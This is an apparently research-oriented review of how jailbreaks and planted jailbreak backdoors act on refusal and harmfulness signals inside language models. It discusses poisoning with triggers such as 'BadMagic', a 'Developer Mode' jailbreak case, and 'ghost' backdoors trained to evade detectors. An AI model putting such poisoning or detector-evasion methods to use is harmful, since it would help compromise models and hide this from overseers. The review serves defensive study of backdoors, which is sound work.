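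Persuasive rewrites, by contrast, often moved the signal to the harmless side, perhaps because they change the meaning of the text and not just what surrounds it. But some of these misses may be due to the detector. On a separate set of prompts used to test content moderation, the Qwen2 version detected only 21.5% of sexual content, then 94.1% once the researchers added a few examples of that kind. A persuasive rewrite may likewise score as harmless because it is unlike the prompts that defined the clusters.

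### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, argue for a common mechanism that involves harmfulness. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference in activations between the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak. One would compute a backdoor direction the same way, with the trigger in place of the jailbreak.

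In the four models Ball and colleagues studied most closely, the vectors for different jailbreak types resembled each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector also stopped many successful jailbreaks of other types, and worked better than subtracting a random vector of the same length. In three of the four models, the vectors pointed partly against a harmfulness direction. The researchers conclude that effective jailbreaks reduce perceived harmfulness in most models, though they found no clear relationship between the size of the reduction and jailbreak success.

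This is weaker evidence against Zhao and colleagues than it appears. Ball and colleagues estimated harmfulness by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. This controls well for style, but the estimate may still mix harmfulness with refusal. They validated it by showing that adding it caused refusals, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors reduced their similarity only slightly, so most of what they share must be something else. As with any steering towards refusal, stopping a jailbreak this way is little evidence of how the jailbreak worked.

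He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, a paper from USENIX Security 2026, found larger differences between jailbreaks. (An earlier version was *JailbreakLens*, by He, Xu and colleagues (2024).) They tested seven jailbreak methods on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. For each attention head, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of a refusing word such as "Sorry" relative to an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for refusal on harmful prompts and another for agreement on harmless ones. The table shows how active each was, where 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful prompts or the agreement head's average on harmless prompts:

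| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CodeChameleon (request as code) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
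| PAIR (rewriting by other models) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Under GCG and PAIR, this model's refusal head was as active as on a plain harmful prompt, while its agreement head went from almost no activity to nearly full strength. These results don't support He and colleagues' summary that every jailbreak both suppresses refusal components and strengthens agreement components. They look more like agreement overriding refusal than refusal being suppressed, and this happened without any change to the weights.

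Arditi and colleagues saw the opposite with their suffix, but they studied a different model, chose eight heads instead of one, and projected the outputs onto a refusal direction instead of comparing the scores of two words. Other heads in Llama-2 could have lost their refusal signal while this one kept it. A head can also influence the reply through later layers, which a direct comparison of word scores misses. The disagreement shows that finding one refusal head at normal strength doesn't rule out reuse elsewhere.

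He and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts using the activations at each layer. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classed DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer, but still classed AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful near the end of the network. He and colleagues say that prompts classed as safe deceive the model's perception of harm. But these results aren't a clean measurement of harmfulness, because the probes use the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. Two of the three kinds of probe also had directions that translated into words such as "Sure", "cannot" and "Sorry".

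The timing also varied. Some prompts produced an immediate answer, while others produced a refusal that turned into an answer partway through. In an AutoDAN example of the second kind, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few words and then faded. Measuring only at the end of the prompt would miss that change.

These results are consistent with attacks sharing a component while also differing from one another. According to He and colleagues, Kirch and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks cause a common shift that linear directions capture, and that individual attack types add their own patterns.

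### Restoring refusal with a few small changes

If jailbreaks differ this much, an average over many prompts may hide how any particular one works. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for the smallest set of changes that makes the model refuse one specific jailbreak prompt. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request the model refuses and a jailbreak version it answers. It pairs the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping some when the lengths differ.

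LOCA then uses gradients to estimate, for every combination of a token and a sparse-autoencoder feature, how far copying that one component from the refused run would move the model's prediction for its first output token back towards the refusal. It makes the most promising patch, recalculates the estimates with that patch in place, and repeats. Recalculating matters because patches interact, so the best pair may not be the two that look best separately.

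In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the refusing first token after an average of six to eight patches in early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it took about nine patches, and worked only in layers from the middle of the network onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 patches. In Llama, the useful patches were mostly on the user's text in an early layer, but by the middle of the network they had shifted towards the template's closing tokens and some punctuation in the request. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal gathers at the end of the prompt.

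One case study used an AutoDAN prompt that told the model to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked about acquiring illegal firearms. Two patches in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on harmless requests for code. So this jailbreak seems to have suppressed an existing harm-related signal and added a competing one, which resembles partial overlap more than either pure account. The explanation was much less clear in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five patches. The last of them strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which Kumar and Ahuja couldn't explain.

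LOCA has an advantage over adding a fixed refusal vector because each patch restores a component to its value in a real refused run. But it picks the patches with the largest estimated effect, and the changes that restore refusal most efficiently may not be the ones that made the jailbreak work. It also measures success by the first output token. This could mislead, because some models refuse and then answer, as in the examples from He and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that the measure sometimes fails.

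### Training a model to answer harmful requests

The other comparison is harmful fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The models then began to accept harmful instructions that weren't in the training data, but the harmfulness score at the last token of the instruction hardly changed, even with 400 training examples. The models had learned to answer such requests while still representing them as harmful.

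A plausible reason is that the training rewarded only the words of the answer. A change anywhere between the harmfulness signal and the reply would have been enough to produce those words, so the model did not need to reclassify the requests as harmless. The choice of training data may also have contributed to this result. Zhao and colleagues generated the compliant answers by steering the original model against its refusal direction, so the new model learned to imitate one whose refusal signal had been suppressed. Answers written by people or by an unrelated model might change the activations differently.

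The effect on refusal is less clear. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, taking the difference in means between harmless instructions and harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now answered. Adding this difference to harmless instructions still made the model refuse them at a high rate, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. They conclude that the refusal direction also survived.

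If so, harmful fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the refusal signal and the reply rather than removed the signal. But the two sets of prompts still differed in harmfulness, and adding a harmfulness direction can also cause refusals. The experiment therefore shows that something that can cause refusal remained, but not that it was the original refusal signal at its original strength.

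He and colleagues found that the main refusal and agreement heads were in the same positions in Llama-2's chat models and the Vicuna models, which are separately instruction-tuned members of the Llama family. This is a small piece of related evidence that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily build new components for a behaviour when suitable ones already exist.

### What this predicts for a backdoor

Both comparisons suggest that a jailbreak backdoor will leave the harmfulness signal largely intact when the trigger is present. Adversarial suffixes mostly didn't lower it, and neither did training on up to 400 harmful examples. Hidden harm, in which the trigger makes the request look harmless to the model, is therefore the least likely of the four possibilities. The exception would be a trigger that changes the apparent meaning of a request, as persuasive rewording does but a single meaningless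 word probably wouldn't.

These results don't agree on refusal. Arditi and colleagues' suffix result suggests that the refusal projection should fall to near the harmless level. The GCG results in Llama-2 and the fine-tuning experiment leave open the possibility that much of the refusal signal remains and something else determines the answer. Suppressed refusal, a downstream override and partial overlap all remain possible.

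These predictions rest on analogy, since none of the models had a trained trigger. Harmful fine-tuning can also weaken refusal on every request, whereas poisoned training has to preserve refusal when the trigger is absent.

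## What a trigger does to the hidden states of a harmful request

Several research groups have examined the activations of models with a trained trigger, usually while developing a defence. In an early comparison, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied six backdoor settings: four in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one in a Llama-2 model trained on poisoned human feedback, and one in a Mistral model that writes insecure code when triggered. It plotted the activations of prompts with and without the trigger at layer 9 of 32, along the directions in which those activations varied most. In every model, the trigger shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction. *BEEAR* therefore treats a backdoor as roughly equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activations, and measuring a single backdoor direction relies on the same assumption.

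The shift is uniform across prompts within one model. Each model has its own activation space, so the plots can't show whether different backdoors shift hidden states the same way relative to the refusal direction. Adding a fixed phrase to every prompt would probably also cause a common shift in a model with no backdoor.

The defence in the same paper searches, without using the trigger, for a vector that makes the model open with a word like "Sure" and makes its usual refusals less likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite that vector. In the models trained on poisoned human feedback, this cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1%. So a vector chosen only to push the model from refusal to agreement was a good enough substitute for the real trigger. This fits the reuse account, but the training may also have made refusals strong enough to override a separate pathway.

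### Fragments of the trigger also work

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, before building their defence, DeCNIP. They used 50 harmful requests to plant three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested the backdoors on 50 other requests. They then replaced each trigger with ten different pieces of it. The table gives the attack success rate for two of the triggers and some of their pieces.

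| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (full trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Current year: 2024 (full trigger) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

Across all three backdoors, the fragments succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time in Llama-2 and between 6% and 60% in Qwen2.5. Moving the third trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", from the start of the request to the end reduced its success from 66% to 18% in Llama-2 and from 38% to 18% in Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues conclude that neither the exact form of a trigger nor its position matters much, but the claim about position is too strong given these drops.

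The fragment results also lack a baseline, because the paper doesn't report how often these models answered the same requests with nothing added. The poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat in the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark complied with about a third of harmful requests without any trigger, so the 32% for "gic" may reflect a general weakening of refusal. That would be unsurprising, since Li and colleagues describe inserting the trigger into every harmful request they used for poisoning. Unless the training data also contained refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, it wouldn't have taught the model to keep refusing them.

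The Qwen2.5 results partly make up for this. With "gic" added, the model answered only 3 of 50 requests, so it presumably answers few requests with nothing added. If so, the fragment "BadMag" must cause most of its 38%. The 66% for the same fragment in Llama-2 is also well above any likely baseline.

A backdoored model can evidently learn to respond to a family of similar strings. This is evidence about how the model detects the trigger, a step that both the reuse account and the separate-pathway account require. It is not evidence about what happens after detection.

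*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes linear probes that learn to recognise triggered prompts from the model's activations. The researchers inserted only the last word of the real trigger into the comparison prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising that word. In Li and colleagues' Llama-2, "2024" alone activated the backdoor 54% of the time, so an unrelated word of similar length would be a safer control for that model than the trigger's last word.

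Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for strings that make the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones. Most of the strings it found were gibberish with no apparent connection to the triggers. Averaged over four attacks on Llama-2, they succeeded on 80.3% of new requests, compared with 82.4% for the original triggers. Many different inputs may activate the same backdoor, or the strings may be working as adversarial suffixes, which come from a closely similar search and can jailbreak models with no backdoor. Testing the strings on the original models would show whether their success depends on the backdoor, but the paper reports results only for the poisoned ones.

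### Closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones

For the hidden-state comparison, Li and colleagues recorded activations for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. They then clustered the activations and compared the groups by average cosine similarity. In Llama-2, they describe the following progression:

- At layer 1, harmful requests with and without the trigger look very similar, and both are far from the harmless ones.
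- At layers 11 and 21, the three groups separate, and the triggered requests move away from the harmful group and towards the harmless one.
- At layer 31, the last layer, the triggered requests are more similar to harmless requests than to the same kind of harmful request without the trigger.

The shift therefore begins somewhere between layers 1 and 11. In their discussion, Li and colleagues rank the similarities but don't give their values, so the difference could be small (for example, 0.81 against 0.79) or large (0.9 against 0.3).

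They conclude that the trigger causes the model to process harmful requests as benign. This is the possibility earlier called hidden harm, which the evidence from adversarial suffixes and harmful fine-tuning made look least likely.

Whether the data support this reading depends on which token position the activations came from, but Li and colleagues don't state it, or say whether they averaged over several positions. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the prompt group by whether the model refuses. If Li and colleagues used that token, the triggered requests might look harmless at layer 31 only because the model is about to answer them.

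The timing of the movement counts against this explanation. Zhao and colleagues saw grouping by refusal in Llama-2 only in later layers, whereas Li and colleagues' triggered requests had started to move by layer 11. The early movement could reflect a change in perceived harmfulness or just the presence of the trigger. Comparing harmless requests with and without the trigger would help distinguish these possibilities, because harmless requests already have little perceived harmfulness for the trigger to reduce.

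The two sets of requests also differ in ways other than harmfulness. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak test requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Li and colleagues removed harmless prompts with question marks or several statements to make the styles more alike. Even so, the hidden states of the two sets were already far apart at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing, so some of the distance probably reflects wording. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a related problem with classifiers that detect harmful prompts from activations. Their accuracy fell sharply on prompts unlike their training data, so the researchers suggested that the classifiers mostly learn surface patterns.

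A triggered request can also be closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones without being close to either. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plots activations at the last input token of a backdoored model and finds that triggered prompts lie outside the distribution of normal prompts. Its backdoor adds a word to the start of the answer, so it may not involve refusal. The plots also use t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. Still, the result suggests that a trigger can move a prompt away from both groups, and Li and colleagues' description of three separate groups in the middle layers is compatible with that.

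They could have answered some of these questions with their own data. In one of their tests, the trigger came before the request, so every token of the request could attend to it, and the request ended in the same word with or without the trigger. Activations at that last word would have been a fairly clean measure of harmfulness.

They could also have separated the successes from the failures, since an average over both hides any difference between them. In Qwen2.5, the full triggers failed on roughly half the requests. If only the requests that the model answered had moved towards the harmless group, the movement would be closely tied to compliance. If the refused requests had moved just as far, then resembling a harmless request evidently wouldn't be enough to get an answer.

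### What the DeCNIP defence adds

Li and colleagues' defence is an intervention, so it provides a different kind of evidence. It weakens individual neurons in the model's MLPs. For each neuron, they compare the mean activation on triggered harmful prompts, A_trig, with a baseline, A_normal, which is halfway between the neuron's means on harmless and untriggered harmful prompts. When both values are positive, the defence weakens the neuron if:

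A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

The thresholds η and λ are set so that only about 0.1% of neurons qualify. In some parts of the MLP, the defence also weakens neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. In Llama-2, the average attack success rate with the original triggers fell from 82.4% to 10.5%.

These neurons clearly matter to the backdoor, but the selection rule doesn't show whether poisoning gave them a new role. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on harmful prompts and 5 on harmless ones, so its baseline is 3 (these activations are invented). If the trigger raises it to 5, the difference is 2 and the ratio is 0.67. Both exceed the paper's thresholds for Llama-2 (η = 1 and λ = 0.25), so the rule selects the neuron, even though 5 is its usual value on harmless requests. The rule would also select a neuron that averages 1 on both kinds of prompt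 and rises to 5 only with the trigger.

A backdoor that reuses existing signals should involve many neurons that normally distinguish harmless from harmful requests, while a separate pathway should rely more on neurons that respond only to the trigger. Li and colleagues don't report how many of each they found. These counts would be easy to add to their analysis and more informative than the overall similarity.

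After the defence, the activations of triggered requests no longer resembled those of harmless ones. They differed from both the harmless and harmful groups in the middle layers and approached the harmful group only in the final layers. The model also went from usually answering triggered requests to usually refusing them, so the late activations matched its usual reply both before and after the defence. This fits the simpler explanation, that the late layers reflect the coming reply, at least as well as it fits a change in perceived harm.

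### A small but consistent fall in the refusal projection

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal signal directly in a backdoored Llama-2 7B chat model. They built 100 pairs of short conversations. The conversations in each pair end with the same harmful request and differ in one earlier word, which is the trigger in one and an ordinary word like "serene" in the other. This is a good design because the trigger doesn't change the end of the prompt, where they measured the signal.

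Zhang and colleagues estimated the refusal direction by difference in means and projected the last token's final-layer activation onto it. With the trigger, the mean projection fell from 71.04 to 67.89, and it fell in 95 of the 100 pairs. Cohen's d for paired data was about 1.18, a large effect by convention. They call this direct proof that the backdoor lowers the refusal signal throughout.

Cohen's d can be misleading here because it measures how consistent the fall is, not how much of the refusal signal the trigger removed. For paired data, it is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The mean fall is 3.15, so the standard deviation must be about 2.7. If both were one hundredth as large, d would be the same.

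To work out how much of the gap between refused harmful prompts and harmless ones the trigger closes, we need the average projection on harmless prompts, which neither the main text nor the appendices give. If that average were 67, the trigger would have closed 78% of the gap. If it were 20, the trigger would have closed only 6%, which would point to a very different mechanism. Dividing the fall of 3.15 by the starting value of 71.04 gives 4.4%, but this treats zero as the level at which the model doesn't refuse.

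The consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems. Every pair replaces an ordinary word with the trigger, which the model has learned to respond to. That swap could easily shift the activations the same way each time along many directions unrelated to refusal. The p-value of about 10⁻²² rules out chance, but not this more plausible explanation. It would be more useful to run two controls, one testing the same word swap in the original model and the other measuring projections onto unrelated directions in the backdoored model.

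Measuring at the final layer causes another problem, because the only step left is to convert the activation into next-token probabilities. If the trigger changes the first word of the reply from a refusing word to an agreeing one, the activation there must change too, whatever caused the switch. A downstream override could therefore lower the refusal projection at this layer while leaving it intact at earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues computed a direction for every layer, so plotting the fall across all layers would have shown where it begins.

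It is also unclear whether the direction came from the original model or the backdoored one, because the paper names only "LLaMA-2-7B". Using the original model's direction could make a large fall look small if poisoning had rotated the refusal signal, but it couldn't create the fall, provided that both halves of each pair went through the same backdoored model.

The study's main gap is the lack of an intervention. Neither the main text nor the appendices describe restoring the lost 3.15 in the triggered conversations or removing it from the untriggered ones. Without such a test, the fall in the projection could be only a side effect of the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) comes closer to such a test by adding a refusal direction to backdoored models as they answer harmful requests and comparing the effect with controls.

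A reading of the hidden states at the last prompt token can also miss a backdoor, because the model may begin with a refusal and then produce harmful text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show this in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*.

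## A suite of backdoored models whose refusal direction barely changes

Most of the studies above examined only a few backdoored models each. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 to test whether an auditor who suspects a particular payload could find its trigger. Some of the models have jailbreak backdoors. Others label harmful prompts as safe when triggered, adopt a harshly negative tone, or disparage a particular person whenever he is mentioned.

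The models are fine-tuned versions of six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the jailbreak backdoors, the training data also contained harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control on the same data without the poisoned examples. Comparing a backdoored model with its control, rather than with the original chat model, separates the effects of poisoning from those of fine-tuning in general.

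### The length of the refusal direction

In a forum post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues plot the length of the refusal direction at every layer of six models, comparing a clean version of each with four backdoored ones. Two of the backdoored versions have jailbreak backdoors and two have backdoors that change the tone of the reply. The researchers report that in four of the six models, the lengths in the backdoored versions match those in the clean one almost exactly. They also name three models in which the backdoored versions have a slightly shorter refusal direction in the middle layers, so at least one model must be in both groups.

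The table shows which of the six models had this gap and the success *ToxScreen* reports for the strongest jailbreak backdoor in each.

| Model | Harmful answers without trigger | Harmful answers with trigger | Refusal direction in backdoored versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% | No gap noted |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% | Slightly shorter |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% | No gap noted |
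| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% | Slightly shorter |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% | Slightly shorter |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% | No gap noted |

Hughes and colleagues judge the gap too small to use for detecting backdoors, which seems right. But they also conclude that a jailbreak backdoor and the model's own "anti-refusal" direction "seem to be unrelated". *ToxScreen* similarly claims that a backdoor's linear representation often doesn't match that of the behaviour it produces. This would favour the separate-pathway account, but the length of the refusal direction can't support that account.

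If they computed the direction as a difference in means, its length is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They don't say whether any of those prompts contained the trigger. If none did, the length should stay about the same under either account, because the training data included refusals of untriggered harmful requests.

In the earlier invented example, harmful prompts had an average refusal projection of 10, harmless prompts 2, and harmful prompts with the trigger 3. If the first two groups differ only along the refusal direction, the direction's length is 10 − 2 = 8. This length is the same in the clean and backdoored models, although the trigger removes nearly all of the signal.

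Even including the trigger in the harmful prompts might not change the length much. The difference along the refusal direction would shrink to 1, but the trigger could also shift the activations by, say, 8 in a perpendicular direction. The new length would be √(1 + 64), or about 8.1, almost the same as before. The refusal direction could also rotate a long way without changing length.

A direct test of reuse would compare how harmful prompts project onto the refusal direction with and without the trigger, in the same backdoored model. Hughes and colleagues had the models, triggers and directions needed for this comparison but don't report it. Their result is much stronger evidence against a simple detector than against reuse.

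The small gaps may exist because fine-tuning weakened some models' refusals in general. The three models with a shorter refusal direction are also the three that most often gave harmful answers without the trigger. This is a loose pattern in six models, and the difference between Qwen3-4B's 13% and Llama-3.2-1B's 11% is negligible. The post also describes the jailbreak and tone backdoors together, so we can't tell whether the jailbreak backdoors account for the gaps.

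TruthfulQA accuracy also changed without the trigger. Jailbreak backdoors lowered it relative to the clean controls, while backdoors that made replies negative raised it. The drop resembles the one Arditi and colleagues found after removing the refusal direction, but many kinds of fine-tuning could change scores on this test.

### Why searching for the trigger doesn't settle the question

Hughes and colleagues also tried to find the triggers with a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts a string to make the payload more likely. The search recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. They then added a term that rewards strings for lowering the projection onto the refusal direction. This version found more effective jailbreaks but also recovered the trigger 0% of the time.

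The search's failure to find the trigger doesn't show that the trigger has nothing to do with the refusal direction. A search of this kind stops at any string that suppresses refusal. If hundreds of strings do so and the trigger is one of them, the search will probably find one of the others.

Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into a similar problem in a 2025 progress report, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*. Their triggers were concepts instead of fixed strings. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. Knowing only the reply, they looked for vectors that produced it when added to the activations on ordinary prompts. They then compared those vectors with sparse-autoencoder features to see which concepts the vectors resembled.

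This worked on all three of their toy backdoors. In one, the researcher searching didn't know the trigger but correctly identified it as astrology combined with prophetic language. A reader pointed out that the fruit result is ambiguous, because the model's trained reply also mentions fruit and the features might have come from the reply instead of the trigger. Qin and colleagues got the same result when they searched using only "I won't answer", but the model had still learned the full sentence.

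The method failed in more realistic settings. They fine-tuned one model on documents falsely claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the banana warning. They found vectors that produced the warning but didn't resemble any peanut feature. A vector can therefore produce a payload without resembling what normally triggers it, which is a good reason not to infer a backdoor's mechanism from the vectors an optimiser finds.

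Qin and colleagues suggested that future searches could target internal signals such as the refusal direction. The *ToxScreen* search with the added refusal term is close to this, and its failure shows that such a target isn't specific enough to identify a planted string. The target also isn't necessary, because *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) recovers working triggers by extracting poisoned examples that the model has memorised and looking for unusual attention patterns and outputs. This method can succeed regardless of how the trigger affects refusal.

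### The curvature score

According to the forum post, a third search did better, recovering the planted trigger 42% of the time by combining the refusal projection with a "curvature" score. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the 0% for gradient search, because this method ranks candidates from a list while the others have to construct a string. The curvature score is more relevant to the mechanism than the recovery rate is.

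Let B be the projection of the residual stream onto the refusal direction, θ the weights in the model's last few layers, and x the input. Hughes and colleagues first consider how sensitive B is to each weight, then how much those sensitivities change when the input changes slightly:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The curvature score, σ₁, is the largest singular value of M. This is the biggest change in the sensitivities that an input change of a fixed small size can cause. For a candidate trigger c, they compare the score with and without it:

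ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

They take σ₁ to measure how tightly the refusal signal is coupled to the weights that produce it. They hypothesise that a planted trigger routes the computation around those weights, so the coupling collapses and ρ is low. An ordinary jailbreak would lower the refusal signal but leave the coupling mostly in place. The results broadly fit this hypothesis. Most unplanted strings with high success rates had a ρ above 0.80, and nearly all the planted triggers were below that. However, each plotted trigger is an average over several kinds of backdoor in one model, including kinds that don't involve refusal.

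Switching off the existing refusal mechanism would lower ρ, as would a separate pathway, which is what "routing around" refusal suggests. Suppose the refusal signal is B = g × w × s, where s is the strength of the harm signal, w is a weight, and g is a gate that is fully open at 1. With w = 2, s = 5 and g = 1, B is 10. The second derivative of B with respect to w and s is g, which is 1 here.

- If a trigger closes the gate to 0.2, B falls to 2 and the derivative falls to 0.2, so ρ is 0.2.
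- If a jailbreak subtracts 8 from the result, B also falls to 2, but the derivative is still 1 and so is ρ.
- If a downstream override leaves the refusal signal alone, B is still 10 and ρ is 1.

In this toy example, only the trigger that acts on the existing refusal mechanism has a low ρ. The low values for planted triggers are therefore evidence against the claim that the backdoor and refusal are unrelated. The trigger somehow changes how the model computes its refusal signal.

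That doesn't show that this change causes the harmful answer. A trigger that shifts the activations a lot could alter σ₁ as a side effect, even if the model produces the harmful answer by a new route. Measuring ρ for the same string in the clean control would show how much of the fall depends on poisoning. Testing the refusal projection and the curvature score separately would also help. If the projection contributes much of the 42%, triggers must usually lower the refusal signal, which the length measurement couldn't test.

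### Holding untriggered activations still

Hughes and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on reuse, though they designed it to test whether an attacker could hide a backdoor from detectors. While training the backdoor, they penalised the model for departing from the original model's activations and outputs on prompts without the trigger. They call backdoors trained this way "ghost" backdoors.

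This penalty should be fairly compatible with a backdoor that uses a separate pathway, inactive without the trigger, but less so with one that has to modify components the model also uses on ordinary prompts. Across eight jailbreak runs in four models, the attack success rate averaged about 9% with the penalty, compared with about 39% in matching runs without it. Backdoors that made the reply negative averaged about 68% with the penalty, excluding the Llama-3.1-8B runs. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty conflicts with the change in representation needed to disable refusal.

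This is some evidence for reuse, but it has two problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty badly damaged the model's general abilities and both kinds of backdoor failed, so those runs provide little evidence about refusal, yet they still count towards the 9%. The best jailbreak run with the penalty, in Qwen3-4B, reached 28%, slightly higher than the 22% for the strongest ordinary jailbreak backdoor in the same model, so the penalty doesn't seem to have prevented the backdoor there.

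The penalty may also work through behaviour rather than shared components. It reinforces refusal by keeping the model's outputs on untriggered harmful requests close to the original ones, and the model may extend that refusal to triggered requests. This could happen under either account.

Their pruning results are even harder to interpret. Removing half the attention heads cut the average success of jailbreak backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Hughes and colleagues think this suggests that refusal suppression depends on relatively few components. But those components could be using mechanisms that existed before the backdoor or new ones, and a pruned model may also give fewer answers coherent enough to count as harmful.

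### Other requests and other triggers

The jailbreak backdoors learned from the BeaverTails collection of harmful requests also worked on requests from StrongREJECT, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. The models had therefore learned something that applies to harmful requests in general, not just memorised answers to particular questions.

This generalisation is consistent with both reuse and a new route. A trigger that suppresses a shared refusal signal would generalise in this way because the same signal governs refusals of many kinds of request, but a new route that amounts to "answer the question when the trigger is present" would generalise just as well. Evidence that a backdoor worked only on topics similar to its training data would be more useful, because it would make a single general switch for refusal less plausible.

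Many random tokens also broke refusal. Hughes and colleagues added thousands of them to harmful requests, one at a time, and measured how often each one broke refusal. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger ranked first, with a 97% success rate, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. In Qwen3-4B, the planted jailbreak trigger ranked only 345th. Across all the kinds of backdoor they tested this way, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

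A token that succeeds half the time without any training can't have its own trained route to compliance. Poisoning may have made the existing refusal mechanism so fragile that almost any odd ending disrupts it, which would fit the reuse account. Or the model may have learned a loose trigger, such as "there is an extra word here", that activates a new route. The fragments that worked in Li and colleagues' models raise the same difficulty, because they also concern how the model detects a trigger.

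A backdoor can detect its trigger loosely. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on several phrases referring to Joe Biden, and references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama then succeeded up to 97% of the time. The Trump and Obama references lowered the curvature ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22, so they seem to affect the refusal computation in much the same way as a trained trigger. Most of the random tokens that worked did not have this effect. The names therefore probably activate the backdoor itself, while at least some random tokens probably work for a different reason, such as a general weakening of refusal.

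### Training a model only to agree

In all these jailbreak backdoors, the poisoned examples contained harmful answers. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used training data with no harmful answers. They fine-tuned models to reply to triggered requests with the single word "Sure", then tested them on new harmful requests that the original models had refused.

With enough training, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B began their replies to triggered requests with "Sure" almost every time. In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer, although their training included no harmful answers. Without the trigger, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

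The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also learned to say "Sure" nearly every time but then stopped, and its attack success rate was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which they think separates agreeing from providing the content. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 learned its training examples more exactly, since they also ended after "Sure". Testing it on harmless requests with the trigger would help distinguish these explanations. If it stopped after "Sure" on those too, the fact that it stopped on harmful requests would have little to do with safety.

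The effect was much weaker when the researchers also removed harmful requests from the training data. Llama-3.2-1B then gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% of untriggered ones, and GPT-3.5 stayed near zero. Tan and colleagues cite a similar result from Kong and colleagues, who found 13% for Llama-3-8B. *From Poisoned to Aware* also includes a backdoor of this general type, in which a trigger learned from affirmative replies can carry over to harmful requests.

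These results show that the Llama models had learned the harmful content before fine-tuning, and that the backdoor changed only whether they gave it. This rules out one extreme version of the separate-pathway account, in which poisoning teaches the harmful answers themselves. The backdoor could still have created a new route from the trigger to content the models already had.

It also doesn't show which internal signal changed. The trigger might suppress refusal, which would produce both "Sure" and the harmful answer. It might make the request look harmless to the model. Or it might only force the first word, and the model would then continue as it would in any reply that began with "Sure". In that last case, the refusal and harmfulness signals could be normal at the end of the prompt.

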